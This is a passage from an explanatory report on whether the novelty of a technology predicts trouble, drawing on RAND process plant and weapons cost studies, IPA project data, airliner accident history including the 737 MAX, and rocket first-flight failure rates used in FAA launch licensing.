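The firms that volunteered may also be unusual. RAND also removed 18 estimates, nearly all because the data were incomplete or inconsistent. A few were estimates that managers had rejected as too high and sent back to be reduced. Such estimates were usually even further below the final cost, so the equation leaves out this cause of overruns, which has little to do with technology.

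The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of design output, while the 34 with at least one averaged 66 percent. This is the study's most convincing result, and it doesn't depend on the equations. Merrow and colleagues advised firms to trust the direction of the effects more than their exact size, and to fit similar equations to their own records.

### Later plants

RAND's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to use the equations. Hess, Hayashi and colleagues applied them to a planned demonstration plant in *An Analysis of the Cost, Schedule, and Performance of the Baseline SRC-I*. Their forecast could have been checked only against the finished plant's results.

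The evidence from later plants is only indirect. Merrow's *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (1986) again found that solids plants performed poorly, with newer plants doing no better than older ones. The failures were again closely related to incomplete knowledge of the balances, and the main difficulties were physical and mechanical, such as abrasion and materials handling, rather than chemical.

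Hazen Research's *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot* describes a separate set of 41 mining and chemical projects that the analyst McNulty compared in 1998. McNulty used nearly the same outcome as RAND, actual versus design throughput, and sorted the projects into four groups by their results. These data would suit a test of RAND's equation, but the sorting does not test it.

Most of the pioneering plants that make fuel from cellulose, the tough material in straw and wood, never reached their design output, and many have closed. This fits RAND's equation, which would have given them low scores because they process solids with new technology. But anyone who was generally pessimistic about new plants would also have expected them to do badly. To test the equation, someone would have to check whether it could tell the worse biofuel plants from the better ones.

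Carbon-capture projects, which separate carbon dioxide from industrial gases to keep it out of the atmosphere, have been studied more systematically. In *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (2020), Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues scored 39 American projects, 20 of which had been built, on 12 attributes. They used two statistical models and the judgement of 14 experts to find out which attributes mattered. Three were important by all three methods: capital cost, the readiness of the technology, and the reliability of the project's income. The most expensive project, Kemper, was to use a first-of-a-kind method for turning coal into gas. Its developers abandoned carbon capture and made the plant an ordinary gas-fired power station.

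The carbon capture results from Abdulla and colleagues support the idea that unproven technology is risky, but they concern whether developers went ahead with a project or abandoned it, whereas RAND studied how well finished plants worked. This difference may explain why the results on project size seem to conflict. Of the 14 most expensive capture projects, developers abandoned 13 and stripped the carbon capture from the other, yet capital cost had almost no correlation with output among RAND's plants (+0.07). Perhaps expensive projects are hard to finance but work normally once built. The capture results are also fragile, since 39 projects provide only about three cases for each attribute.

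Abandoned projects like these are missing from RAND's sample, so it may understate the harm that novelty does.

### The consultancy's figures

The largest later data set belongs to Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy founded by Merrow that has advised companies on large projects since 1987. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on nearly 1,300 projects that involved some innovation. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check the figures. IPA also sells advice on managing such projects, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that they are risky and that good management helps.

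According to Merrow, novelty still predicts lower output, but its effect depends heavily on the material. Each new step reduces output by 2.6 percent of planned production in plants that process liquids and gases, and by nearly 8 percent in those that process a uniform solid. Plants with three new steps averaged 65 percent of planned output when they processed a uniform solid, and less than half when they processed mixed solids such as raw ore or household waste.

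In RAND's equation, each new step lowered a plant's output by 9.69 percent of design capacity, whatever the material. The later figures also show new steps lowering output, but the one for liquids and gases is barely a quarter of RAND's. Equations fitted to small samples often exaggerate effects in this way. The comparison is inexact, because Merrow does not publish the full equations behind the newer figures and IPA's definition of a new step explicitly includes familiar equipment with an unfamiliar feedstock, but it is still the best available evidence on how well the 1981 result holds up.

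The later start-up averages may be too favourable because they leave out the worst failures. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* reports that plants with more new steps take longer to start up, but it excludes plants that never reached steady operation, since their start-up time would be infinite.

First-year output also differs from lifetime output, so a measure that predicts a bad first year may not predict a bad investment. Merrow and colleagues argued in 1981 that a plant that works badly after 12 months rarely improves much without expensive rebuilding. *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess, 1985) concluded that the basic problems of innovative plants typically take four or five years to fix. Both may be right if the rebuilding takes several years.

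### New combinations of proven steps

A company can also build a plant entirely from proven steps that nobody has linked before. RAND expected such combinations to cause occasional trouble, but they added nothing to either equation. IPA's figures contradict this. After allowing for new steps, Merrow reports that each new combination, or integration, is associated with:

- 2.7 percent more cost growth after the company approves the budget;
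- half a month more in start-up;
- a loss of 4.7 percent of design output in months 7 to 12;
- a fall of 2.5 percent in the share of balances known from earlier plants.

The disagreement most likely arose because RAND studied too few plants. It found a correlation of −0.29 between new combinations and output, but with 43 plants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.54 to just above zero. RAND's failure to detect an effect therefore does not show that there was none.

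A second possibility is that the balances concealed the effect, though on the published numbers this explains very little. When engineers join two proven steps for the first time, they know less about what will flow between them. RAND's equation already includes the balances, so any harm that came through them would not count against the combination. But a fall of 2.5 points in known balances would lower output by only 0.8 points in the equation, far less than 4.7. Merrow suspects the real fall is considerably larger, because project teams often discovered later that balances they had reported as known were unreliable.

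That discovery is a problem for RAND's best predictor of output. Engineers in RAND's study rated the balances years after start-up. If teams overstate what they know before start-up, a rating made at that stage will be less accurate. One of Merrow's examples is a project to make aviation fuel from biological materials. The team skipped the pilot plant, tested only laboratory-grade feedstock, and added a second reactor and extra catalyst as precautions. Well into detailed engineering, they concluded that they could not complete the heat and mass balances, and stopped the project indefinitely.

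About half of IPA's innovative projects are new combinations of existing steps, so a count of new steps would give them a score of zero. Many teams don't regard these projects as innovative. Sutton, writing for the insurer New Energy Risk in *A Healthy Check-In with F.O.A.K. Reality*, repeats IPA's figures and reports seeing similar problems in practice. The insurer's experience mildly supports the figures, but they still come from one private source.

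### Setting money aside

If novelty makes overruns predictable, companies could simply add money to their estimates. This addition is called a contingency. RAND's data show roughly how large it would have had to be at each stage:

| When engineers made the estimate | Error range usually assumed | Average estimate as share of final cost | Addition needed to correct the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 49% | 104% |
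| Before project definition was complete | ±30% | 62% | 61% |
| At the end of project definition | ±20% | 78% | 28% |
| With at least 30% of engineering done | ±10% | 83% | 20% |
| With engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 93% | 8% |

The estimates in the sample were much too low on average, whereas the usual ranges treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. Some estimates included a contingency that RAND could not separate out, so the last column shows what was needed on top of it. The column's figures are averages for a sample of mostly innovative plants and would be too high for routine ones.

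Companies don't seem to have learned to make such additions. In IPA's data, each new step is associated with 3.1 percent more cost growth but only 0.3 percent more contingency. The typical contingency is 8 or 9 percent of the estimate, and the average is only 11 percent even for the most innovative projects. Merrow blames company politics rather than estimators misunderstanding the risk. A larger contingency makes a project look less profitable, so its supporters have a reason to keep the figure low.

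Some firms began to adjust their estimates after seeing RAND's early results. Merrow and colleagues warned that anyone who applied the equation to those adjusted estimates would correct for the same problem twice. If many firms used the measure, it would also look less accurate, since a firm that has budgeted for novelty will no longer overrun because of it.

### Inexperience and haste

In RAND's data, a technology's first use in the United States or Canada had a stronger negative correlation with output (−0.53) than its first use by the company (−0.34). This suggests that technology new to a whole industry is worse for output than technology new only to its owner. The comparison is limited, however, because a technology's first use on the continent is usually also the company's first.

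IPA's figures suggest that inexperience matters more, at least for cost. When a technology is new to the company but not to the industry, cost growth is 8 percent higher on average, more than the effect of two new steps. Experience may also explain why the same amount of novelty raises costs more in some industries than in others. In oil refining, each new step is associated with an 11 percent overrun, far more than in chemicals. Merrow points out that refiners innovate only occasionally and so lose the necessary skills. But refiners also undertake over 30 percent of their major projects in response to environmental rules, compared with 8 percent in chemicals, and companies often start such projects late and plan them badly.

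Merrow also reports that the loss of output from each new step more than doubles when some of the owner's departments, such as operations or maintenance, are missing from the project team. RAND had collected data on managers' authority, experience and turnover, but found no relationship with cost strong enough to use. Myers and Devey (1984) returned to those data in *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes*, but described their analysis as exploratory because the data were so limited.

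Haste is harder to rule out as an explanation. Almost half of the projects with significantly new technology in IPA's data were allowed to spend extra money to finish sooner, compared with about 30 percent of all projects. Haste could therefore be confounded with novelty, as in the fan example, where the boldest designs were also the most rushed. Merrow does not report how much of the 3.1 percent overrun per new step remains when rushed projects are compared only with other rushed projects.

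## Weapons and aircraft: ratings of technical advance, and accidents in service

Merrow and colleagues took their method from weapons studies that were also done at RAND. In the 1950s the US Air Force chose between proposed aircraft and missiles partly by estimated cost, and RAND, its adviser, had to decide how far to trust the estimates. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 fighters, bombers, transport aircraft and missiles. They divided the latest estimate by the earliest, so a ratio of 2 means that the expected cost had doubled.

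The average ratio was 6.5, though one missile with a ratio of 57.6 accounts for much of that. Part of the increase was due to inflation, and part arose because the Air Force usually bought fewer weapons than planned, which made each one more expensive. Two analysts separately corrected for both effects and arrived at averages of 3.2 and 2.4. They disagreed most about the missiles. The first analyst put the ratio for one missile at 14.7, and the second put it at 6.4.

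Technical experts sorted the systems by the size of the technical advance that each required:

| Advance sought | Systems | Average ratio (first analyst) | Average ratio (second analyst) | Range (first analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 to 14.7 |

The ratio rises with the rating, but it varies widely among the systems rated as large advances. By the first analyst's figures, four of the ten systems in that group stayed within about 10 percent of the early estimate, while the other six cost roughly four to fifteen times their estimates. For three of the four that stayed close, the earliest surviving estimate dated from fairly late in development, when engineers already knew much more about the design.

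Matching the ratios of individual systems across the study's tables shows that five of the ten large advances were missiles. Among aircraft alone, the first analyst's averages for small, medium and large advances are 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6, a much smaller increase than when missiles are included. Part of the apparent effect of technical advance may therefore be due to missiles, which were then a young technology with few experienced builders. But the three systems with late estimates were all aircraft, and leaving them out raises the average for aircraft with large advances to about 5, based on only two cases.

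Most of the weapons came close to their required performance. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing speed or range targets than for overspending, so when they had difficulties they usually let costs rise or delivery slip. Ten systems with usable dates entered service an average of two years late. Problems with a new design mostly raise costs for an air force, rather than causing the lost output that plant owners often face.

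### Turning the ratings into an equation

Summers (1965), in *Cost estimates as predictors of actual weapon costs*, used 68 estimates for 22 systems, made at different stages of development. RAND engineers rated how much each project had to improve on the state of the art, and the ratings ran from 5 to 16. Harman and Henrichsen (1970), in *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction*, give the resulting equation as:

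Actual ÷ estimated cost = 11.9 × e^x, where x = 0.097t − 0.032tA − 0.311A + 0.015A² + 0.008L − 0.075(T − 1940)

- A is the rating of technical advance.
- t is the fraction of the development programme that had passed when someone made the estimate.
- L is the length of the programme.
- T is the calendar year of the estimate.

In the equation, estimates improve as engineers learn. The expected ratio falls between the start and the end of development by 20 percent for a project rated 10 and by 34 percent for one rated 16, so early estimates are especially unreliable for ambitious projects.

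However, the direct effect of the rating is odd. At the start of development, the expected ratio for a project rated 16 is 61 percent higher than for an otherwise identical project rated 10, but the ratio for a project rated 5 is also 54 percent higher. There is no good reason to think that easy projects overrun almost as badly as the hardest ones. The curve bends because Summers included a squared term and chose the most satisfactory of several forms after trying them on the data. The terms for programme length and calendar year had much stronger statistical support than those for technical advance.

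The calendar term also roughly halves the expected ratio every decade, so the equation predicts that estimators would start to overestimate costs at some point in the 1960s, but they continued to underestimate them. Harman and Henrichsen gathered data on 15 programmes from the 1960s and found that, for projects of similar length and difficulty, costs exceeded estimates by about as much as in the 1950s. The typical overrun had fallen somewhat because the military was attempting shorter and less ambitious projects.

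This second sample is useful because the original equation was not based on it. In both decades, larger technical advances usually went with larger overruns. In one version of Harman and Henrichsen's model, the effect of programme length almost disappeared in the 1960s data while the effect of technical advance grew. This is some evidence that the ratings were not just a proxy for length. But only a few people at RAND supplied ratings, which Harman and Henrichsen call crude. The raters assessed the 1960s programmes when most of the costs were already known, so hindsight may have influenced their ratings, as it may have for the process plants.

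### Engines ahead of the trend

In the early 1970s Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson, also at RAND, found a way to measure the novelty of aircraft turbine engines without asking for opinions. These engines had improved fairly steadily for decades, so they could use an engine's measurable performance to estimate roughly when it would be expected to appear. If it appeared earlier, the number of years it was early could serve as its novelty score.

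Nelson (1979), in *An Approach to the Life-Cycle Analysis of Aircraft Turbine Engines*, gives a later version of the equation, which he fitted to 26 American military engines from 1942 to 1972:

Expected date = −856.4 + 110.10 ln(temperature) + 11.41 ln(pressure) − 26.08 ln(weight) − 16.02 ln(fuel consumption) + 18.37 ln(thrust)

The date is the quarter in which the engine should pass the 150-hour test that the US military required of new engines, counting the last quarter of 1942 as 1. Temperature is the temperature of the gas entering the turbine, in Fahrenheit degrees above absolute zero. Pressure combines how strongly the engine compresses air with the greatest air pressure it meets in flight. Fuel consumption is the fuel burned per hour for each pound of thrust. The signs are what an engineer would expect, since later engines ran hotter and produced more thrust while weighing less and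 burning less fuel for the same thrust.

The J79, which powered the F-104 Starfighter and the F-4 Phantom, had a turbine temperature of 2,160 degrees, a pressure term of 18,056, a weight of 3,225 pounds, a fuel consumption of 0.87 and a thrust of 15,000 pounds. The equation gives an expected date of quarter 69, near the end of 1959. The engine passed its test in quarter 57, near the end of 1956, three years ahead of the trend. A slightly cooler and heavier engine would have lost most of this lead. Lowering the temperature by 100 degrees makes the expected date a little over five quarters earlier, and adding 10 percent to the weight makes it about two and a half quarters earlier.

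A flaw in the score is that any delay lowers it, because it is the expected test date minus the actual one. The J40, another engine in Nelson's data, was so troubled that the Navy eventually gave up on it. Its performance was typical of quarter 35, but it did not pass its test until quarter 45, so it counts as two and a half years behind the trend. A project that was bold when it began can therefore look conservative by the time it finishes. To predict trouble, a planner would have to use the intended test date, which might be too optimistic.

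Nelson found that engines further ahead of the trend cost more to develop. In *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, Nelson and Timson (1974) had already used the expected date in equations for development and production costs. These results concern how much the engines cost, not how far costs exceeded the estimates.

Nelson's scores look more sensible for groups of engines. Commercial engines were about two and a half years behind military ones with the same characteristics, as one would expect, because airlines care more about reliability than speed. Improved versions of 13 existing engines also fell further behind the trend as they developed, because their designers had to work around hardware already in production.

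### Tests on later aircraft and engines

The trend has not held up well as a predictor. Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2002), in *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*, refitted a slightly different version of the equation to 105 engines. Fuel consumption and thrust were no longer significant, and the coefficient for thrust had the wrong sign. Several of the inputs rise and fall together (thrust and weight had a correlation of 0.91), which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

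They then revised the equation and checked whether engines ahead of the trend took longer to develop. Across 48 turbofans, the jet engines that most modern aircraft use, the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in development time. A second version accounted for 5 percent, which was still not statistically significant. In both versions, engines ahead of the trend took slightly less time. The flaw in the score could produce this result by itself, because a long development delays the test and so makes the engine look less advanced.

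A cruder measure, whether an engine was new or a derivative of an earlier one, did better. Together with hours of full-scale testing, it helped predict development time. New engines with advanced technology also cost more than derivatives. But Younossi and colleagues recommend their development equations only for the earliest stage of planning, because the errors were large.

Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005), in *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, ran a stricter test on fighter aircraft. They fitted a trend to 19 American fighters that first flew before 1960, using top speed, reliability, payload and missile range, and used it to predict the first flights of seven later ones. The trend accounted for 94 percent of the variation among the earlier fighters, with a typical error of about three years. For the later fighters the average error was 6.45 years, and six of the seven flew later than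 predicted. Apparently, either progress in those four characteristics had slowed or designers had begun to pursue others. A novelty score based on this trend would have labelled nearly every later fighter conservative. Comparing each aircraft with the best of its predecessors instead reduced the average error to 4.43 years, which is still more than the J79's lead.

Designers' changing priorities are a general problem for scores of this kind. *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (Alexander and Mitchell, 1984) estimated similar equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that a list of product characteristics could not reliably measure technological change because it always leaves something out. For example, a major innovation that makes an engine quieter or easier to repair may not raise its score at all.

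### Readiness levels in weapon programmes

Technology readiness levels do not require a trend, because assessors rate each technology by the tests it has passed. For weapons, the most contested step is from level 6, where a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, to level 7, where a prototype has worked in actual flight or other operational use. GAO treats a technology as mature at level 7, while the Pentagon has generally let programmes begin full development at level 6.

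In its 2006 review of 52 weapon programmes, GAO reported that development costs had grown by about 35 percent on average in programmes that began with immature technologies, compared with about 5 percent in those that began with mature ones. This agrees with the RAND ratings. But only a small minority of the programmes had begun with all their critical technologies mature, so the lower average is based on few cases. GAO also did not adjust for the type of weapon or the quality of management. Officials who wait for a technology to mature may also insist on realistic budgets, which would explain some of the 30-point gap.

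Younossi and colleagues reproduce a scale that the US Navy used to rate engines by how much each one changes an earlier engine, which makes it closer to a measure of novelty. An existing engine running at reduced performance scores 1.0, one with a redesigned hot section 4.0, a derivative of the same type 6.0, and a new design in a new class 9.0. An engine could score 9.0 even if every technology in it had already flown on some test aircraft and so stood at readiness level 7. Those readiness ratings would be little evidence of whether the technologies work together.

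### Accidents after entry into service

Development doesn't remove every defect. Nelson reports that the military often spent more on improving an engine after its qualification test than on all of its development before it. Commercial engines took five to seven years to mature, according to Nelson, and airliners were carrying passengers during those years.

Over the longer term, newer designs are much safer. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The first includes the Comet and the Boeing 707, and the second has more capable autopilots. The third has electronic displays and computers that manage navigation, and the fourth has fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. In Airbus's statistics, the first generation's lifetime rate of fatal accidents per flight is more than ten times the fourth's.

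Some of this improvement has causes other than the aircraft. Air traffic control, pilot training and weather forecasting all improved over the same decades, and old airliners often end their careers with poorer airlines that fly to worse-equipped airports. Comparing generations within the same years corrects for the general improvements but not for the differences between airlines and airports. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since all its current airliners are in the fourth generation while the 737, its main rival's best-selling aircraft, is in the third. Still, the difference is tenfold, so even allowing for these factors, newer designs are unlikely to be more dangerous over their lifetimes.

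Older editions of Boeing's annual accident summary plotted accident rates by years since an aircraft's introduction. The rates started high and then fell, and recent generations started at much lower rates than the first jets did. So a new type can be more dangerous in its first years than later, and still be safer than the aircraft it replaces.

The early record of any single type contains very little information. Suppose a new airliner has a true rate of 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights and makes 100,000 flights in its first year. It has a 98 percent chance of having no fatal accident that year. If it has one, its recorded rate will be 10 per million, fifty times the true figure. Analysts can reduce this problem by pooling many types, but this mixes airliners that differ greatly in how new their designs were. Early rates also can't show whether an improvement came from repairs to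 the aircraft or from crews learning to fly it. Accident investigations provide better evidence on that.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 flights. Comets flew much higher than earlier airliners, so the difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air was much larger, and every flight stretched the metal and let it relax. Investigators put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, when a crack spread from the corner of a window.

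De Havilland had recognised this new danger and run what looked like a thorough test for it. Its own test section had survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, but engineers had previously loaded the same section to about twice its working pressure to prove its strength. The overload had slightly stretched the metal where the stress was greatest, which made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

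The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, and it had three fatal crashes in its first four years. In June 1988 one flew into trees during a low, slow pass at a French air show. In 1990 another came down short of the runway at Bangalore after its crew let the speed fall with the engines idling. In 1992 a third hit a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators thought its crew had most likely meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but, with the autopilot in a different mode, had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "3.3" for the first setting and "33" for the second.

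In at least two of these crashes the crew misunderstood what the automation was doing, and none happened because the new controls broke. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked less alike. Almost any novelty measure would have given the A320 a high score in 1988. That score would have been a fair warning about the aircraft's first few years, but misleading about the next thirty, as the A320 family went on to have one of the best safety records of any airliner.

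### How certification law tests for newness

Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must certify that its design meets safety standards. Officials wrote those standards for the aircraft that existed at the time. Under US law, if a "novel or unusual" design feature makes the existing standards inadequate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must write special conditions that give an equivalent level of safety. This provides a yes-or-no measure of novelty for each design feature.

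Recognizing that a design is new can identify a danger without removing it. In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, requiring a design that would prevent uncontrolled overheating. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, one of them in a fire, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures by then would have been about 1 in 74,000. Regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. They had correctly judged the battery to be new, but they relied on an estimate that nobody could yet check against experience in service.

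A separate rule covers changes to aircraft that already have a certificate. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole design again. For smaller changes, the manufacturer can amend the old certificate, but under the changed-product rule it must meet the latest standards if the change is significant. A change is significant if it alters the general layout or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. Even then, the manufacturer can keep to older standards for areas that the change does not affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or would add little to safety.

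This is reasonable because parts with decades of safe service have a record that no new part can match, and a rule that made every improvement as expensive as a new aircraft would discourage improvements. The risk is that each change may look small compared with the previous design while the changes together are dangerous.

### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a certificate that dated from 1967. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software called MCAS that could tilt the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor on each aircraft gave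 faulty readings. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing presented MCAS on the 737 MAX as an extension of a function that already adjusted the tail on earlier 737s, and had used a system of the same name on a military tanker. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, which the MAX's did not. The first design for the MAX acted only when both the angle of the wing to the airflow and the force of the manoeuvre indicated a problem, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds, dropped the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Many of the FAA's specialists did not know the full details of this later version.

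An international panel of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification in 2019 thought that MCAS used the tail in a way the standards did not cover, and that the FAA would probably have examined it more closely if its staff had understood this. As with the Ariane 5, engineers trusted something because it had worked elsewhere. The Ariane 5 software was unchanged but ran under new conditions, while engineers expanded MCAS itself after people had judged it to be familiar.

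Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a faulty MCAS as a known type of tail malfunction and respond within seconds, as they had learned to do on older 737s. In the actual emergencies, the bad sensor set off other warnings, including ones about speed and altitude, and the tail moved in bursts instead of continuously. The first crew's manuals did not describe MCAS. Boeing had obtained an exception from the newer standard for cockpit alerts by arguing that meeting it would be impractical in a design as old as the 737's.

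Haste is a plausible rival explanation. Boeing was under pressure to catch up when it launched the MAX in 2011, soon after a major American customer ordered a re-engined version of the A320. But money also affected how new the aircraft appeared. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Each difference Boeing acknowledged from the previous 737 could have made that requirement more likely. The panel recommended that regulators examine the combined effect of all changes on the whole aircraft and its crew, instead of each change separately. That would make hidden interactions easier to find, though regulators would still depend on the manufacturer for a complete list of the changes.

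## Rockets: new vehicles, new builders and credit for flown parts

Airliners crash so rarely that a new model's first year is little evidence of its safety. Rockets fail much more often. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, an online launch catalogue, lists 395 failures in 7,012 attempts to reach orbit, or about 6 percent, so even first flights leave a usable record. Launch regulators need that record because, before they license a rocket that has never flown, they have to estimate its chance of failure to work out the danger from falling debris.

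### What counts as a new rocket

Of 29 new rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002, 14 failed on that flight, according to The Space Review's *First flight facts*. That is 48 percent, eight times the rate for all launches since 1980. The article counts a rocket as new if its builders did not derive it directly from an existing one, even if the two share some components. The 14 failures include flights that left a working payload in a poor orbit.

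Two other counts of wholly new rockets give similar figures. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) counts 21 failures and two partial successes among the first flights of 48 rocket families going back to the 1950s. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) lists 11 failures among 22 "brand new" rockets since 1990. But a NASA analysis, *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018), found a far lower rate.

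| Count | Rockets included | Flights | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Not derived from an existing rocket, worldwide, 1980–2002 | First | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| Day | First of each family, worldwide, 1950s–2006 | First | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| Seradata | "Brand new", worldwide, 1990–2013 | First | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Cross and Vesely | New or significantly modified, American, experienced developers only, 1980–2017 | First and second | 15 of 151 (10%) |

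The figure is low mainly because Cross and Vesely define "new" more broadly. They include any model with a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters, so the Atlas 5 and the Delta 4 each appear nine times in their list, once for each version. Cross and Vesely also leave out developers with fewer than five successful launches, which tend to have the worst first-flight records.

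Together, the different definitions form a rough scale of novelty. Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017), in *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, found that the rocket caused a failure or a serious problem on 52 of 795 American flights from 1980 to 2015, or 6.5 percent. The rate is about 10 percent for early flights of mostly modified models, and close to half for wholly new rockets. But there is no sharp line between a repeat and a modified model. Go and colleagues saw no fall in the rate of design and manufacturing errors over those 36 years, and they suspect that constant upgrades had made rockets with the same name dissimilar.

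### The vehicle or the builder

Many new rockets come from new companies, so a high failure rate on first flights could be due to inexperience. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, separated new developers from experienced ones in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). Between 1980 and 2002, developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73 percent), while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28 percent).

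These are almost certainly the same 29 flights that The Space Review counted, but the FAA counts one fewer failure. The FAA is concerned with public safety, so it counts a flight as a failure if it could have dropped debris on someone. The missing failure was probably a rocket that flew safely but left its payload in a poor orbit.

Novices did much worse, but the samples are small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 39 to 94 percent for novices and from 10 to 53 percent for experienced developers. If experience made no difference, novices would do this much worse by chance about 2 percent of the time.

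Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, however. If veterans' new rockets were as reliable as the average launch, with a 6 percent chance of failure, the chance of five or more failures in 18 flights would be about 1 in 300. A new design therefore seems to be risky even for experienced builders, and a new builder adds to the risk. The record includes no novices who copied a proven rocket, so we can't tell how badly a novice would do with a familiar design.

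Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap:

- New companies often start with small rockets. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on launches, found that medium-sized rockets have been the most reliable. Seven of the 11 small rockets in its data succeeded on their first flight.
- Some companies deliberately fly early and learn from the failures, while traditional government programmes try to find the weaknesses on the ground.
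- New companies may have less money for testing.

The causes of failures also suggest that the builder matters. Go and colleagues attributed 48 percent of the 52 failures and serious problems to processes such as manufacturing, assembly and software, and 35 percent to design. Poor manufacturing can make even a proven design fail. But they classified each case by what investigators recommended afterwards, and a company may prefer to change a procedure because redesigning a part costs more, so the 48 percent may overstate the role of processes.

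Rockets were not much safer on their second flights than on their first. According to The Space Review, experienced companies failed on 33 percent of first flights and 38 percent of second flights, while new companies failed on 73 percent and 57 percent. This fits the defect-removal model, since one flight exposes only a few of a rocket's hidden defects. New companies failed on 33 percent of third flights, but much of this improvement came from selection, because many of the companies that failed earlier did not survive to fly again.

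### How the regulator turns the record into a number

In 2000 the FAA proposed to assume a 31 percent chance of failure on each of a rocket's first 15 flights, whoever had built it. The 2005 guide replaced this with a more flexible method. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, an analyst starts from the record of vehicles that people "developed and launched in similar circumstances". The guide lists five factors for judging similarity:

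- the design of the vehicle;
- how the developer built and tested it, especially as a complete system;
- the relevant work experience of the team;
- the results of similar vehicles that the same operator has launched;
- the country.

Of the five factors, only the first is purely about the design. The FAA acknowledged that there were too few launches to sort them by all five, and that the developer's experience made a large difference, so in practice the analyst could use the two groups above. A developer counted as experienced if it had produced at least one rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33 percent or less, which a rocket could achieve with two successes in two flights.

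The analyst uses the upper end of the 60 percent confidence interval for the failure rate, rather than the observed rate itself. At that failure rate, a record at least as good as the observed one would occur only 20 percent of the time. The upper end is about 86 percent for 8 failures in 11 flights, and about 40 percent for 5 in 18. The margin above the observed rate is larger when there are fewer flights, which is sensible for a rule that protects the public.

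After two flights, the method switches to the rocket's own record. Two successes give an estimated failure probability of 28 percent, and two failures give 72 percent. The switch is rather abrupt, because the builder's background no longer affects the estimate. After two successes, a novice's estimate drops from 86 to 28 percent, the same as a veteran's.

The 2005 guide was never binding. The current regulation, published on eCFR, keeps the requirement to account for similar vehicles when a rocket has flown fewer than two times, and extends it to individual stages. It does not prescribe the 60 percent limit or any other formula. An older rule with similar wording, *14 C.F.R. § 417.224*, was in effect until March 2026.

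In August 2025 the FAA asked for comments on draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. It recommends keeping the record of similar vehicles in the estimate after the second flight, which would remove the abrupt drop. It also lets analysts weight each earlier flight from 0 (not at all similar) to 1 (equivalent). The criteria for similarity now include the maturity of the technology, the rigour of testing and the company's safety culture, though outsiders can rarely observe the last two.

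The draft also includes a check on the estimates. An operator should reconsider its method if a rocket's two most recent failures are fewer than 1 ÷ (1.5 × P) flights apart, where P is the predicted chance of failure. If P is 8 percent, the limit is about eight flights.

One example in the draft divides new operators' new rockets into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. In one group, 10 of 14 first and second flights failed, compared with 4 of 27 and 5 of 26 in the other two. The FAA does not say which combination defines the worst group, but elsewhere it describes "brand new" developers as those with no experience and a new engine. This suggests that inexperience increases the risk of failure most when the engine is also new. However, anyone who tries several ways of grouping 67 flights is likely to find one that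 separates failures from successes well.

### First flights since 2020

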